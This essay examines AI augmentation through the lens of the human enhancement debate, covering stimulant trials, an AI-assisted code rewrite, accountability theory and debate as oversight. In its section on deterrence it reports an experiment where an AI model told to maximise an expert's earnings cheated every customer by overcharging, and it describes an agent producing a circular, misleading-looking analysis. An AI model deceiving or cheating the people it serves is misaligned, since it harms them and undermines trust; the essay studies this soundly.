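# Cognitively augmented people and everyone else: lessons from the human enhancement debate

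## Cognitive enhancement and when using AI is a case of it

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities, such as memory, attention or reasoning, above their usual level. Bioethicists have argued about it since the 1990s, mostly in relation to drugs, brain implants and genetic changes. Many of their arguments concerned a future in which some people would think far better than others. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now brought about something like that future by giving some people large gains in what they can do. The older arguments bear on whether people with such gains stay accountable to people without them.

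AI augmentation is a gain in what a person can accomplish through AI tools or through AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, whether or not the person's unaided abilities change. People with a biomedical or AI gain are augmented, and everyone else is unaugmented. The difference is one of degree, since almost everyone has some augmentation from things like coffee and search engines.

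### What counts as enhancement

In ordinary speech, music lessons and eyeglasses enhance people, but bioethicists use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), they usually reserve it for biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. On this definition, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) is a treatment for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but for a student without the disorder it is an enhancement, if it works.

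The restriction to biomedical means reflects where the debate began. Doctors wanted to know what they owed to patients who were not ill, and insurers wanted to know what they had to pay for. The memory of twentieth-century eugenics also made people wary of proposals to change bodies and genes, but not of other aids to thinking, such as libraries. The encyclopedia entry acknowledges that electronic tools, training and social practices also raise moral issues. The restriction is therefore a historical convention, and it gives no reason to think that a gain from a machine matters less than a gain from a drug.

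In *Smart Policy*, the philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2009) dropped the restriction and defined cognitive enhancement as any amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities through internal or external systems for processing information. This includes education, the World Wide Web and email. They were even willing to include institutions such as peer-reviewed journals and the convention against personal attacks in an argument. They chose this broad definition for a practical reason. A cheap, safe pill might improve cognition as much as some extra years of schooling, and a policy-maker who looks only at biology will miss the easier ways of getting the same result.

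The wide definition has a problem that Bostrom and Roache had already described in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008). They considered a series of cases that ran from laser eye surgery through contact lenses, glasses, and software that enlarges text to a personal assistant who handles all the paperwork. Unless an enhancement has to be somehow internal to the person, every technology counts as one and the concept distinguishes nothing. But anyone who adds that requirement has to say where the inside of a person ends and why that boundary should matter morally. In 2008 the assistant was the absurd end of the series, but AI agents that handle paperwork are now ordinary products, and we need to decide whether using one counts as enhancement.

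Their other examples show that whether a change counts as therapy or enhancement has little to do with where people stand relative to one another. Suppose a neurological disease costs a woman one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread in a population) of cognitive capacity. If she started two standard deviations above the average, she is still above average while ill, and curing her is therapy. A man who rises from two standard deviations below the average to one below has had an enhancement but remains behind most people. The capability gap, which is the difference in what two people can do once their enhancements and tools are counted, is a more useful measure for relations between people.

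### The debate in outline

The best-known case against enhancement came from the President's Council on Bioethics, which the physician and ethicist Leon Kass chaired under George W. Bush. Its 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, accepted using medicine to treat the sick but questioned using it to improve the healthy. Gordon (2024), in *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, summarizes the main objections. Kass held that enhancement separates performance from effort, leaving people with trivial achievements. The political philosopher Michael Sandel thought that the credit for a drug-assisted success belongs more to the pharmacist than to the person who took the drug, and feared that control over our talents would increase our responsibility for them. Another objection is that people who alter their own faculties become less true to themselves. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on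 the council with Sandel, argued that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could break up.

Bostrom and Roache call such critics bioconservatives. John Harris, Julian Savulescu and Bostrom defend enhancement. Harris argued that enhancement is good for the same reasons as schooling and vaccination, and that people often have a duty to pursue it. Savulescu argued that parents have moral reason to select the child with the best prospects. Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that much of the opposition was merely attachment to the status quo, and they proposed a test for this bias. Under the test, someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one.

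Allen Buchanan shifted the debate somewhat by treating enhancements as one more kind of valuable innovation, like literacy or the mobile phone, and asking which institutions would spread them quickly and which would leave them with the rich. His approach applies more easily to AI than the debate over human nature does, because it does not depend on whether the improvement is inside a person's body.

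Much of this debate is about whether taking a drug makes the user's own life better or worse. The literature on doping in sport also covers the other competitors, because a contest depends on a presumption of equality that one athlete's drug use can undermine. Four more terms help describe effects on other people. Accountability is a relation in which one party must inform and answer to another, who can judge the answer and impose consequences. A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have, such as first place in an examination. An absolute benefit, such as relief from a headache, keeps its value however much others have. Competitive pressure is pressure to adopt something because other people have adopted it, without any threat or order.

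The remaining terms concern the character and moral status that augmented people might have. Moral character is a person's stable dispositions to act well or badly, such as honesty, fairness and concern for others. Moral enhancement means deliberately improving those dispositions or moral judgment. Moral status is how much a being counts morally in its own right, compared with other beings. A post-person is a hypothetical being with a higher moral status than a person.

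### How well the drugs work

Psychologists have tested the drugs that people were already taking for cognitive enhancement. Most of this research covers three prescription stimulants: modafinil, which treats the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and methylphenidate and d-amphetamine, which both treat ADHD. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who had slept normally. It expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the drug and placebo averages divided by the spread of scores.

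| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| d-Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 |

An effect of 0.2 is small by convention, and would lift someone from the middle of the placebo group to about its 58th percentile. Methylphenidate helped some abilities more than others, with effects of 0.43 on recall, 0.42 on sustained attention and 0.27 on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Modafinil reliably improved only the updating of working memory (0.28). Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine brings no improvement and that researchers can probably drop it. That conclusion is stronger than their figures support. The estimate for d-amphetamine is as high as methylphenidate's, but results vary so much between studies that the true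 effect could be zero or moderate.

Other reviews found effects of similar size. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* combined 19 placebo-controlled trials and found an overall effect of 0.10. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* covered 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate with 1,409 participants. It found a medium effect on delayed memory, but also signs that journals had favoured positive results, and it judged the effects overall to be "probably modest". The true effects may be even smaller, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable data, and many of those reported no effect. Nearly all the research also covers single doses and short laboratory tests, which is not how a student uses the drugs before an exam.

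Small gains on tests of memory and attention might still add up to better work on a hard problem. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this with the knapsack problem. Participants see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of items that participants need a method, because guessing does not help much. Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session in random order, and nobody present knew which was which. They tried eight problems twice at each session.

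Participants solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that share. The value of the knapsacks they submitted fell slightly, but their effort rose. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made about six more moves. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they had on the hardest ones on placebo. The value gained per move dropped on all three drugs. People's first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests that their search had become less systematic. Those who worked more productively than average on placebo often fell below average on a drug, while less productive people tended to move up.

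This was one trial with 40 people and single doses, and the researchers chose their statistical models by how well they fitted the data instead of fixing them in advance. The reversal in particular needs to be replicated, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence. Scores on standard tests of memory, planning and reaction time did not predict how the drugs would affect anyone's problem-solving, so even a real gain on such tests is a poor guide to performance on a task that combines these abilities. The available drugs would have done very little to enhance the elite in the bioethicists' scenarios.

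### The scale of AI augmentation

In *Smart Policy* (2009), Bostrom and Roache reported that biomedical methods typically improved performance on some test by 10 to 20%, whereas memory techniques could improve a narrow skill by 1,000% and computers already outperformed the brain in many respects. They thought drugs had one advantage, which was that a drug that improves working memory helps a little with every task that uses it, while a tool helps a lot with one task. General-purpose AI has removed much of that advantage, because the same model can debug a program and summarise a contract.

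A software project from 2026 gives an idea of the size of the gain. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a widely used toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, in a programming language called Zig, and memory-handling errors kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of code in Rust, with no time for other improvements. He completed the port in 11 days with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

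Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. Other copies reviewed the code, with instructions to assume it was wrong and find the errors. When the copies started to undo one another's work, Sumner had their instructions changed. He then used Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks, to establish that the new program behaved like the old one.

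The job suited AI unusually well because it was a translation and the tests for success already existed, which is seldom true of a lawyer's or a manager's work. Sumner knew the code intimately. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the year of team labour is his own estimate. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic's own coding tool had switched to the Rust version in June and that "barely anyone noticed", and the rewrite went out to all users in August with *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). Even if Sumner's estimate were four times too high, the gain would still be far larger than any in the drug trials.

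### Whether AI enhances the person or only the result

Sumner achieved far more than he could have alone, but it is less obvious that he himself improved. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, illustrate the distinction with a calculator, which does a long multiplication correctly without making its user better at arithmetic. An enhancement in their full sense must change how the person functions, either by improving an ability beyond the normal or by adding a capability that normal people lack. They expect that AI systems that advise people on decisions may well fail this requirement, so they propose a broader category, intellectual augmentation, which covers every improvement in decision-making and mental performance, whether it comes from a true enhancement or a useful tool.

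According to the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, an external object can become part of someone's mind, but only if it is reliably available and regularly used, its information is easy to reach, and the person accepts that information more or less automatically. Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who consults a moral adviser on his phone everywhere and always believes it. If the thesis is right, the device's ethical reasoning is also Theodore's. They point out that this argument for treating the device as part of Theodore depends on the thesis, which many philosophers reject.

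It also has the odd consequence that the careless user has the larger mind. Sumner fails the condition of automatic acceptance because his method was to distrust what Claude produced until it had passed other checks, while Theodore meets the condition because he believes everything.

A stricter position also requires that the person deserve credit. It holds that AI enhances a person only if the system has become part of that person's extended mind and the person can fairly take credit for what they achieve with it. Otherwise the person merely acts as if more intelligent, and the gain is at best a quasi-enhancement. For example, in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. An employee of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, placed its stones on the board. He physically made the winning moves, but nobody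 would praise him for the strategy or suppose that he had become a great player. Both conditions are harder to meet the more a system does on its own, and AI agents do a great deal on their own.

But credit comes in degrees, and most AI users are not in the position of the man at the Go board. Gordon describes a heart surgeon whose glasses display the patient's vital signs and medical history during an operation. The surgeon infers from them that a complication may be coming. The display makes this inference much easier, but an amateur in the same glasses would still miss it, so the surgeon's ability explains most of the success. Sumner belongs somewhere between the man at the Go board and the surgeon. He wrote little of the code, but he chose the method and recognised when it was going wrong, and a person who knew nothing about Bun could hardly have done either.

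Whether using AI is cognitive enhancement probably depends, then, on the definition. It plainly is on Bostrom and Roache's wide definition, and it is not on the standard biomedical one. On Erler and Müller's, it depends on whether the person's own functioning changes. The choice of definition makes less difference than one might expect to people on the other side of a capability gap. A rival toolkit, for example, faces the same 11-day rewrite whether the skill behind it is Sumner's or the AI's.

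### How AI help differs from an improved brain

The location of the skill does matter in other ways. First, AI help can stop. A genetic change would last for life, and someone who takes modafinil can at least keep a supply. A person whose advantage depends on an online model loses it when the provider closes the account or the network fails. Other people can therefore restrain augmented people by cutting off their access, an option mostly missing from the bioethicists' scenarios of permanently superior minds.

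This means of checking belongs first to the company that supplies the AI, because users rent most AI help. Willison put the cost of porting Bun at about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, and remarked that Anthropic's employees do not have to pay. A competitor would have had to pay and also to wait, because Sumner did much of the work with a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Erler and Müller also warn that a company could build an adviser to steer users towards choices that profit the company or its business partners. An account of who answers to whom therefore has to include the supplier, which often has influence over what an augmented person does.

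AI help also changes quickly. AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas a modafinil tablet has the same effect it had twenty years ago. The gap between two people can therefore widen or close without either of them learning anything. Robert Sparrow's worry that genetically enhanced children would become obsolete once better edits were available applies less to AI users, who can switch to the next model if they can afford it. But after learning one model's weaknesses, they may find that its replacement fails in different ways.

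Finally, the help may leave a person's unaided skill unchanged, or weaken it through lack of practice. Erler and Müller do not think this is always a loss. They see nothing foolish in handing retirement savings to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and never learning to invest. They are more troubled by someone who defers to a machine on serious moral choices and can defend them only by repeating its reasons. They think such a person has failed to develop an important part of himself and would have trouble answering for those choices to anyone they had harmed. As an alternative, some researchers have proposed a Socratic adviser, which would ask people questions and leave the conclusions to them.

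## How people hold one another to account, and what a capability gap changes

Accountability includes more than answering for a choice to the people it harmed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) sets out the other parts in order to study the European Union, but its account also fits private relationships. Bovens calls the party that has to answer the actor, and whoever can demand an account, such as a court, a parliament or a single superior, the forum. The actor explains what it did, the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

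Bovens traces the word "accountability" to Norman bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the landholders of England declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. In those days the weak accounted to the strong. Now officials answer to citizens, who have much less power and usually know less about the matter at hand, so accountability in this modern sense has always had to work across a gap.

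Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences. A minister who publishes every document is transparent, but is not accountable if nobody can dismiss, fine or shame them. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined career, and the body hearing the account need not impose them itself. In many countries an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. So one party can investigate and another can punish, which helps people who have a vote or a right to sue but lack the expertise to investigate.

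### How each step can fail

An augmented person can do more than anyone else has time to check. No human reviewer could have read all the code in Sumner's port of Bun in the time it took him to produce it. AI agents also worsen what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people take part in a large organisation's decisions that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. Someone who works through dozens of agents can blame the model, the company that built it or a colleague who wrote the instructions.

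Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual for his or her own share. He considers the last of these morally the best, but it suits AI agents poorly because nobody can fine or disgrace an agent. If the user is treated as the person at the top and answers for everything the agents do, the injured party at least does not have to reconstruct what happened inside the system.

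The questioning can also fail, because the forum may be unable to check the explanation, and sometimes the actor has none to give. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an AI agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute measure. Unless directed otherwise, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used to predict it. This circular method produced an accuracy of about 90% and a report that looked finished. Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 handed in work with this error.

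The researchers then asked participants about their own work. Those with more experience of data science scored 51% on understanding, and the others scored 22%. Two of the experts had noticed the circularity, but none of the novices had. Two designers submitted complete reports but could not explain how their models worked. Even so, three of the eight experts scored zero, and the low scorers among them had left most of the work to the agent. People who trusted AI more were also more confident in what they had produced, although it was no better, so a questioner can learn little from a confident answer. The sample was small, and the time limit forced people to choose between finishing the task and understanding it, as many workplaces do.

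Consequences fail when the actor can foresee and avoid them. Bovens counts anticipation among the benefits of accountability, because officials who expect a bad verdict often change their policies beforehand. But an actor who predicts the forum's verdict well enough can instead change only what the forum will examine. He can move his assets out of reach, or keep each separate act just inside the rules. With AI, he could also test a scheme against thousands of simulated audits before trying it.

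### A worked example of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard treatment of punishment in 1968, and a simple version of it shows how much a capability gap can matter. An adviser can gain *g* by cheating a client. The client or a regulator detects the cheating with probability *p*, and the adviser then pays a penalty *F*. Cheating brings no net gain on average if the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, is at least *g*. In the table, *F* is always 40.

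| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before augmentation | 10 | 0.3 | 12 | Yes |
| Larger gain only | 20 | 0.3 | 12 | No |
| Lower detection only | 10 | 0.1 | 4 | No |
| Larger gain and lower detection | 20 | 0.1 | 4 | No |
| Larger gain, improved detection | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | Yes, barely |

Either change alone breaks deterrence here. With both, detection has to rise fivefold to restore it. Raising the penalty to 200 while leaving detection at 0.1 would also work, but the adviser may not own that much, and an honest adviser convicted by mistake would face the same penalty. Criminologists have also generally found that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

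The calculation assumes that the adviser knows all three numbers, cares only about the average outcome, and has no conscience and no reputation to lose. It also assumes that a cheat who is caught keeps the gain. If the court takes the gain back on top of the penalty, getting caught costs 60, and a detection rate of one in three is enough.

Most people are less selfish than the assumption of pure self-interest implies. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments on markets where customers cannot judge the service they buy, as with car repairs or medical treatment. Each customer had a large or a small problem. The expert could see which it was, then chose whether to provide a cheap or an expensive treatment and which one to charge for. No rule prevented cheating in the basic version, and nobody would meet the same partner twice, yet only about 30% of the human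 experts tried to cheat any of their four customers.

The result changed when an AI model made the expert's decisions. Told to maximise the expert's earnings, the model always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may behave better. But the purely self-interested adviser in the table describes an agent with a single objective better than it describes the person who sends it. If so, handing decisions to agents removes a restraint that used to support accountability.

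### Whether justice depends on rough equality

Thomas Hobbes's argument for common rules assumes that people can hurt one another. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or by joining with others, and he thought people were even more equal in mind than in body. Since nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, everybody has a reason to accept common rules and a power that enforces them. The argument gives no such reason to a person who really is safe alone.

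In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no property rights against us. He thought humans stood in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in the same way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. That example is a reason not to rely on the stronger group to judge how large the gap is.

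The obvious reply is that justice does not rest on mutual threat. Robbing a man is still unjust after he becomes paralysed and can no longer hurt the robber. John Rawls held that dividing goods according to people's power to threaten is not a conception of justice at all. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry separated justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality. Under the first, people keep terms because they would lose too much by breaking them, while the second requires terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Allen Buchanan, who also ties being a person to the capacity for mutual accountability, argued in 1990 that people have basic rights because of what they are and what they need, regardless of what they can contribute or threaten.

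These replies seem right about what augmented people would owe to others, but they do not show that augmented people would meet those obligations. Hume's passage is still a plausible forecast of how the strong behave. But the conditions Hume describes are a long way off. AI does not make anyone's body harder to injure, and an AI user depends on electricity, suppliers and customers. The unaugmented can still join forces, as Hobbes said the weak could, and they can vote.

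Even if the strong treated them gently, as Hume proposed, the creatures in his example could not demand kindness or complain when it stopped. Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, built his account around this problem. He holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in his or her life at will and without check. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), recounts Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because everything he does depends on the master's continuing good mood. Sparrow applied this idea to proposals for altering other people's moral motives by biomedical means, arguing that those who control such a technology would dominate those they alter, however good their intentions.

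On this view, superior ability is not wrong in itself. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but the patient can refuse the operation, go to another hospital, complain or sue. Without those options, the surgeon would be a master, even if a kind one, though her skill would be the same. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that the ideal of non-domination is impossible to meet, since a large enough group of citizens could always unite to overpower anyone, including the institutions meant to protect people. This is a good objection to treating non-domination as all or nothing. It matters less if domination comes in degrees and the risk depends on how hard it would be to abuse a power and get away with it. By that standard, even kind and competent augmented people would need checks on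 their power.

### How people check experts they cannot match

People can hold those with greater ability to account, as patients do with doctors, by relying on experts to investigate or by judging results that anyone can see. A patient can ask for a second opinion, a shareholder relies on auditors, and a court hears expert witnesses for both sides. Bovens describes disciplinary tribunals in which doctors judge how far another doctor's conduct met the profession's standards. Voters rarely understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can remove a government when prices rise.

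Liability holds experts responsible for results, and Erlei's experiments suggest that it can draw more customers to experts, especially to AI ones. With no rules in force, 66% of customers were willing to approach a human expert, but only 44 to 50% would approach an AI acting for one. Once Erlei required experts to fix whatever problem the customer had, about 78% of customers entered the market, whether they faced a human or an AI, and both markets reached about 84% of the possible total earnings.

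However, the rule did not stop experts from overcharging for small problems, and the basic version of the AI did so every time. Each group of four customers earned 7.6 points with the AI, compared with 10.1 with human experts, while the experts' own earnings rose from 5.2 to 12.4. A sanction protects people only against the conduct it covers. The experiment also enforced liability automatically, whereas a real client has to discover that something went wrong, prove it and pay a lawyer.

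Rival experts help in a different way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether lay people can judge between AI models that know more than they do. The researchers paired true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges chose the statement they believed, read a short debate between two copies of the same AI model, each defending one statement, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false in half the cases, accuracy showed no real change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

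These numbers are less impressive than they look. Random guessing would score 50%, so the debates took people from worse than chance to somewhat better, and a group that starts low has more room to improve. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several judges combined their answers by weighted voting, which gives some support to the idea of a jury.

The difference may arise partly because a lone adviser can hide evidence. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments with human advisers found that many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A rival adviser has a strong reason to point it out. Carro and colleagues' debaters had identical abilities and disagreed only because the researchers had told them to, so a useful opponent needs to be trying to win but doesn't need to be wiser than the first adviser.

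Other results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with firm prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged claims with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who had help judging an AI model's answers did no better overall, at least when the model was already highly accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues on four games in which a weaker party oversees a stronger one. Debate did best of the methods they tried, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger party improved. Rivalry probably helps across a moderate capability gap, but nobody has shown that it works across a very large one.

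### When the checkers fail

Intermediaries could also fail because all the competent judges are augmented themselves, though this would not necessarily prevent accountability. Only doctors can judge some medical errors, and tribunals of doctors do discipline other doctors. The danger is greater when the judges also share an interest with the people they judge. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001, had the expertise it needed, but in 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

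Augmented professionals could come to share interests as a class. Hospital doctors who rely on the same AI model all have a reason to resist a finding that using it was negligent. An auditor and the firm it audits may rent the same model from the same company. They will then tend to miss the same errors, and the supplier could cut off either one's access. A cleverer auditor would not solve these problems. The better remedies are older ones, such as paying the checkers from another source, assigning some of them to argue the opposing case, and letting lay people decide the outcome.

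AI might also strengthen the other side. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that AI agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants and brokers. An agent could compare contract terms, challenge an unfair charge, or find other customers with the same grievance and organise a joint complaint. A joint complaint is an example of Hobbes's combination of the weak, which agents would make much easier to organise. People who use such help are themselves partly augmented, so the capability gap also narrows.

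But the targets of the complaints may be able to keep the agents out. Websites block agents by technical means and forbid them in their terms of service. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agents that act on its site, and Pattison and colleagues see early rulings moving towards a standard that requires an agent to have the website's permission as well as the user's. Such a standard would let a firm block its customers' best means of checking it. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent, that agents should declare whom they act for, and that websites should restrict agents only as much as needed to prevent a concrete harm. They argue that agents could help consumers, but they do not test whether agents do so. Their argument also assumes that the agent is loyal to its user and competent to judge.

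It is also uncertain how competent an AI checker would be. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, well above the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI models gained little from reading debates between stronger ones. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while another's seemed to fall from 85% to 79%. A cheap AI checker could therefore mislead someone who relies on it to check an expensive AI adviser.

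Public bodies face the same problem, though with larger budgets. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says accountability includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning". If a regulator audits AI-assisted firms by hand, its chance of detection will gradually fall towards the 0.1 in the worked example.

### A duty to disclose enhancement

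All these checks depend on somebody knowing there is something to look into. *Moral and social reasons to acknowledge the use of cognitive enhancers* (Garasic and Lavazza, 2016) proposes that people in competitive selection, and in jobs such as medicine or flying, should have a duty to tell examiners, employers or supervisors, but not the public, about the enhancing drugs they take. Garasic and Lavazza accept that adults may take such drugs, and offer disclosure as a milder measure than a ban. They expect a tax to fail because people would buy the drugs elsewhere.

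One argument concerns fairness. In one example, Steve and Laura compete for promotion in a test that rewards speed as well as knowledge. Steve takes Adderall, a brand of amphetamine, and offers Laura a tablet, which she refuses. He answers fewer questions, but faster, and wins. The other argument concerns the harm that many secret users can do together. In another example, Sumeet passes the tests for ambulance drivers on Ritalin and keeps taking it at work, so the service has hired him for abilities he has only while on the drug. On the night of a terrorist attack he has run out, his reflexes are slow, and he takes a wrong turn.

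The drugs available in 2016 were a weak basis for this proposal. Garasic and Lavazza admitted that the evidence that they worked was not robust, and later trials found small effects. They expected their argument to extend to technological devices, and AI fits their premise much better than the drugs did because it gives larger gains and leaves no trace in the blood.

Evidence from hiring confirms that hidden help makes the information selectors use less reliable. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. In April 2023, the site gave some workers a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. The link between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the worker got a reply weakened by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. Workers who wrote their own letters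 therefore got less credit for them. Employers turned to workers' past records on the site, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

AI assistance sometimes makes people easier to judge accurately. In experiments on hiring and start-up investment, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, found that applicants' access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4 to 9% less accurate overall. But it made evaluators more accurate about applicants from countries where English is not the main language, because AI helped the real experts in that group more than the others. A rule that treats all assistance as concealment would lose this benefit.

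The harder question is whether people would comply. Garasic and Lavazza would use surprise blood tests to catch people who hide their drug use, and would then disqualify them. The calculation in the worked example depends on both the tests and the penalty. There is no equivalent test for AI use, and Cui and colleagues call current detection software error-prone and unreliable.

People may also be penalized for admitting that they used AI, and anyone who expects this will be tempted to say nothing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used such software to estimate that 56% of applicants in the latest admissions cycle it studied had sent at least one essay written mainly by AI. Those applicants were less likely to get in than otherwise similar applicants who did not use AI. Disclosure can even increase reliance on AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*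 (2026), creators in one experiment who expected an audience to learn of their AI use put less of themselves into the work and gave the AI more control, because they thought the audience would discount their contribution anyway.

An employer would also learn very little from a bare declaration once most applicants use AI. The employer needs to know what an applicant can do alone, and whether the same tools will be available on the job. Sumeet's case was dangerous because his supply could run out during an emergency. A translator who will have the same software at work every day deceives nobody by using it in the test. A supervised examination without AI measures unaided skill directly and does not depend on applicants' honesty. Employers could also offer separate routes with different requirements and learn from which one each applicant chooses. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows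 in a mathematical model that such a two-track system can recover, without a further test, whatever value applicants' reports still have. In the model, this value shrinks towards zero as applicants become more unequal in their skill at polishing their reports.

The case for disclosure is stronger when an augmented person acts for someone else. In one of Erlei's experiments, experts could choose the instructions that their AI followed, for example to maximise their own earnings or the joint earnings of both sides. With no liability rule, the market reached 52% of its possible earnings when the instructions were hidden and 74% when customers could read them. The share of customers who chose a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. In markets where every AI had the same selfish instructions, publishing them did not raise total earnings, because customers had no better AI to choose. Erlei could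 guarantee that each AI really had the instructions on display, but a client outside the laboratory would need an auditor to confirm it.

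## When one person's added ability is another person's loss

In Garasic and Lavazza's example, Laura might have lost the promotion even if Steve had told the examiners about his Adderall. An employer who wants fast workers may not care why they are fast. Steve would then have deceived nobody, but Laura would still have been worse off because he took the tablet. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, writes that competitive disadvantage is probably the harm people mention most often in discussions of enhancement. Complaining about this harm is awkward because it can occur without anybody doing anything wrong.

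### Goods whose value depends on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in his 1970s book *Social Limits to Growth*. He thought that people waste their effort when they all pursue such goods, because "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better", a line that Roache (2008) quotes in *Enhancement and Cheating*. The political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later applied the idea to how a society should distribute education. By their definition, which Brighouse (2004) gives in *More on Positional Goods*, a positional good's value to its holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good.

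The same good can be positional in one respect and not in another. Learning statistics helps someone understand a medical trial no matter how many other people learn it, but it helps her less in getting a job if every other applicant has learned it too. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014), which criticizes Brighouse and Swift, describes how far they extend the idea. Health is partly positional because a healthier applicant can work longer hours and so beat a sicker one to a job. Wealth can matter by comparison even when nobody is competing, because people who have much less than those around them may lose self-respect or be unable to join in what everyone else does.

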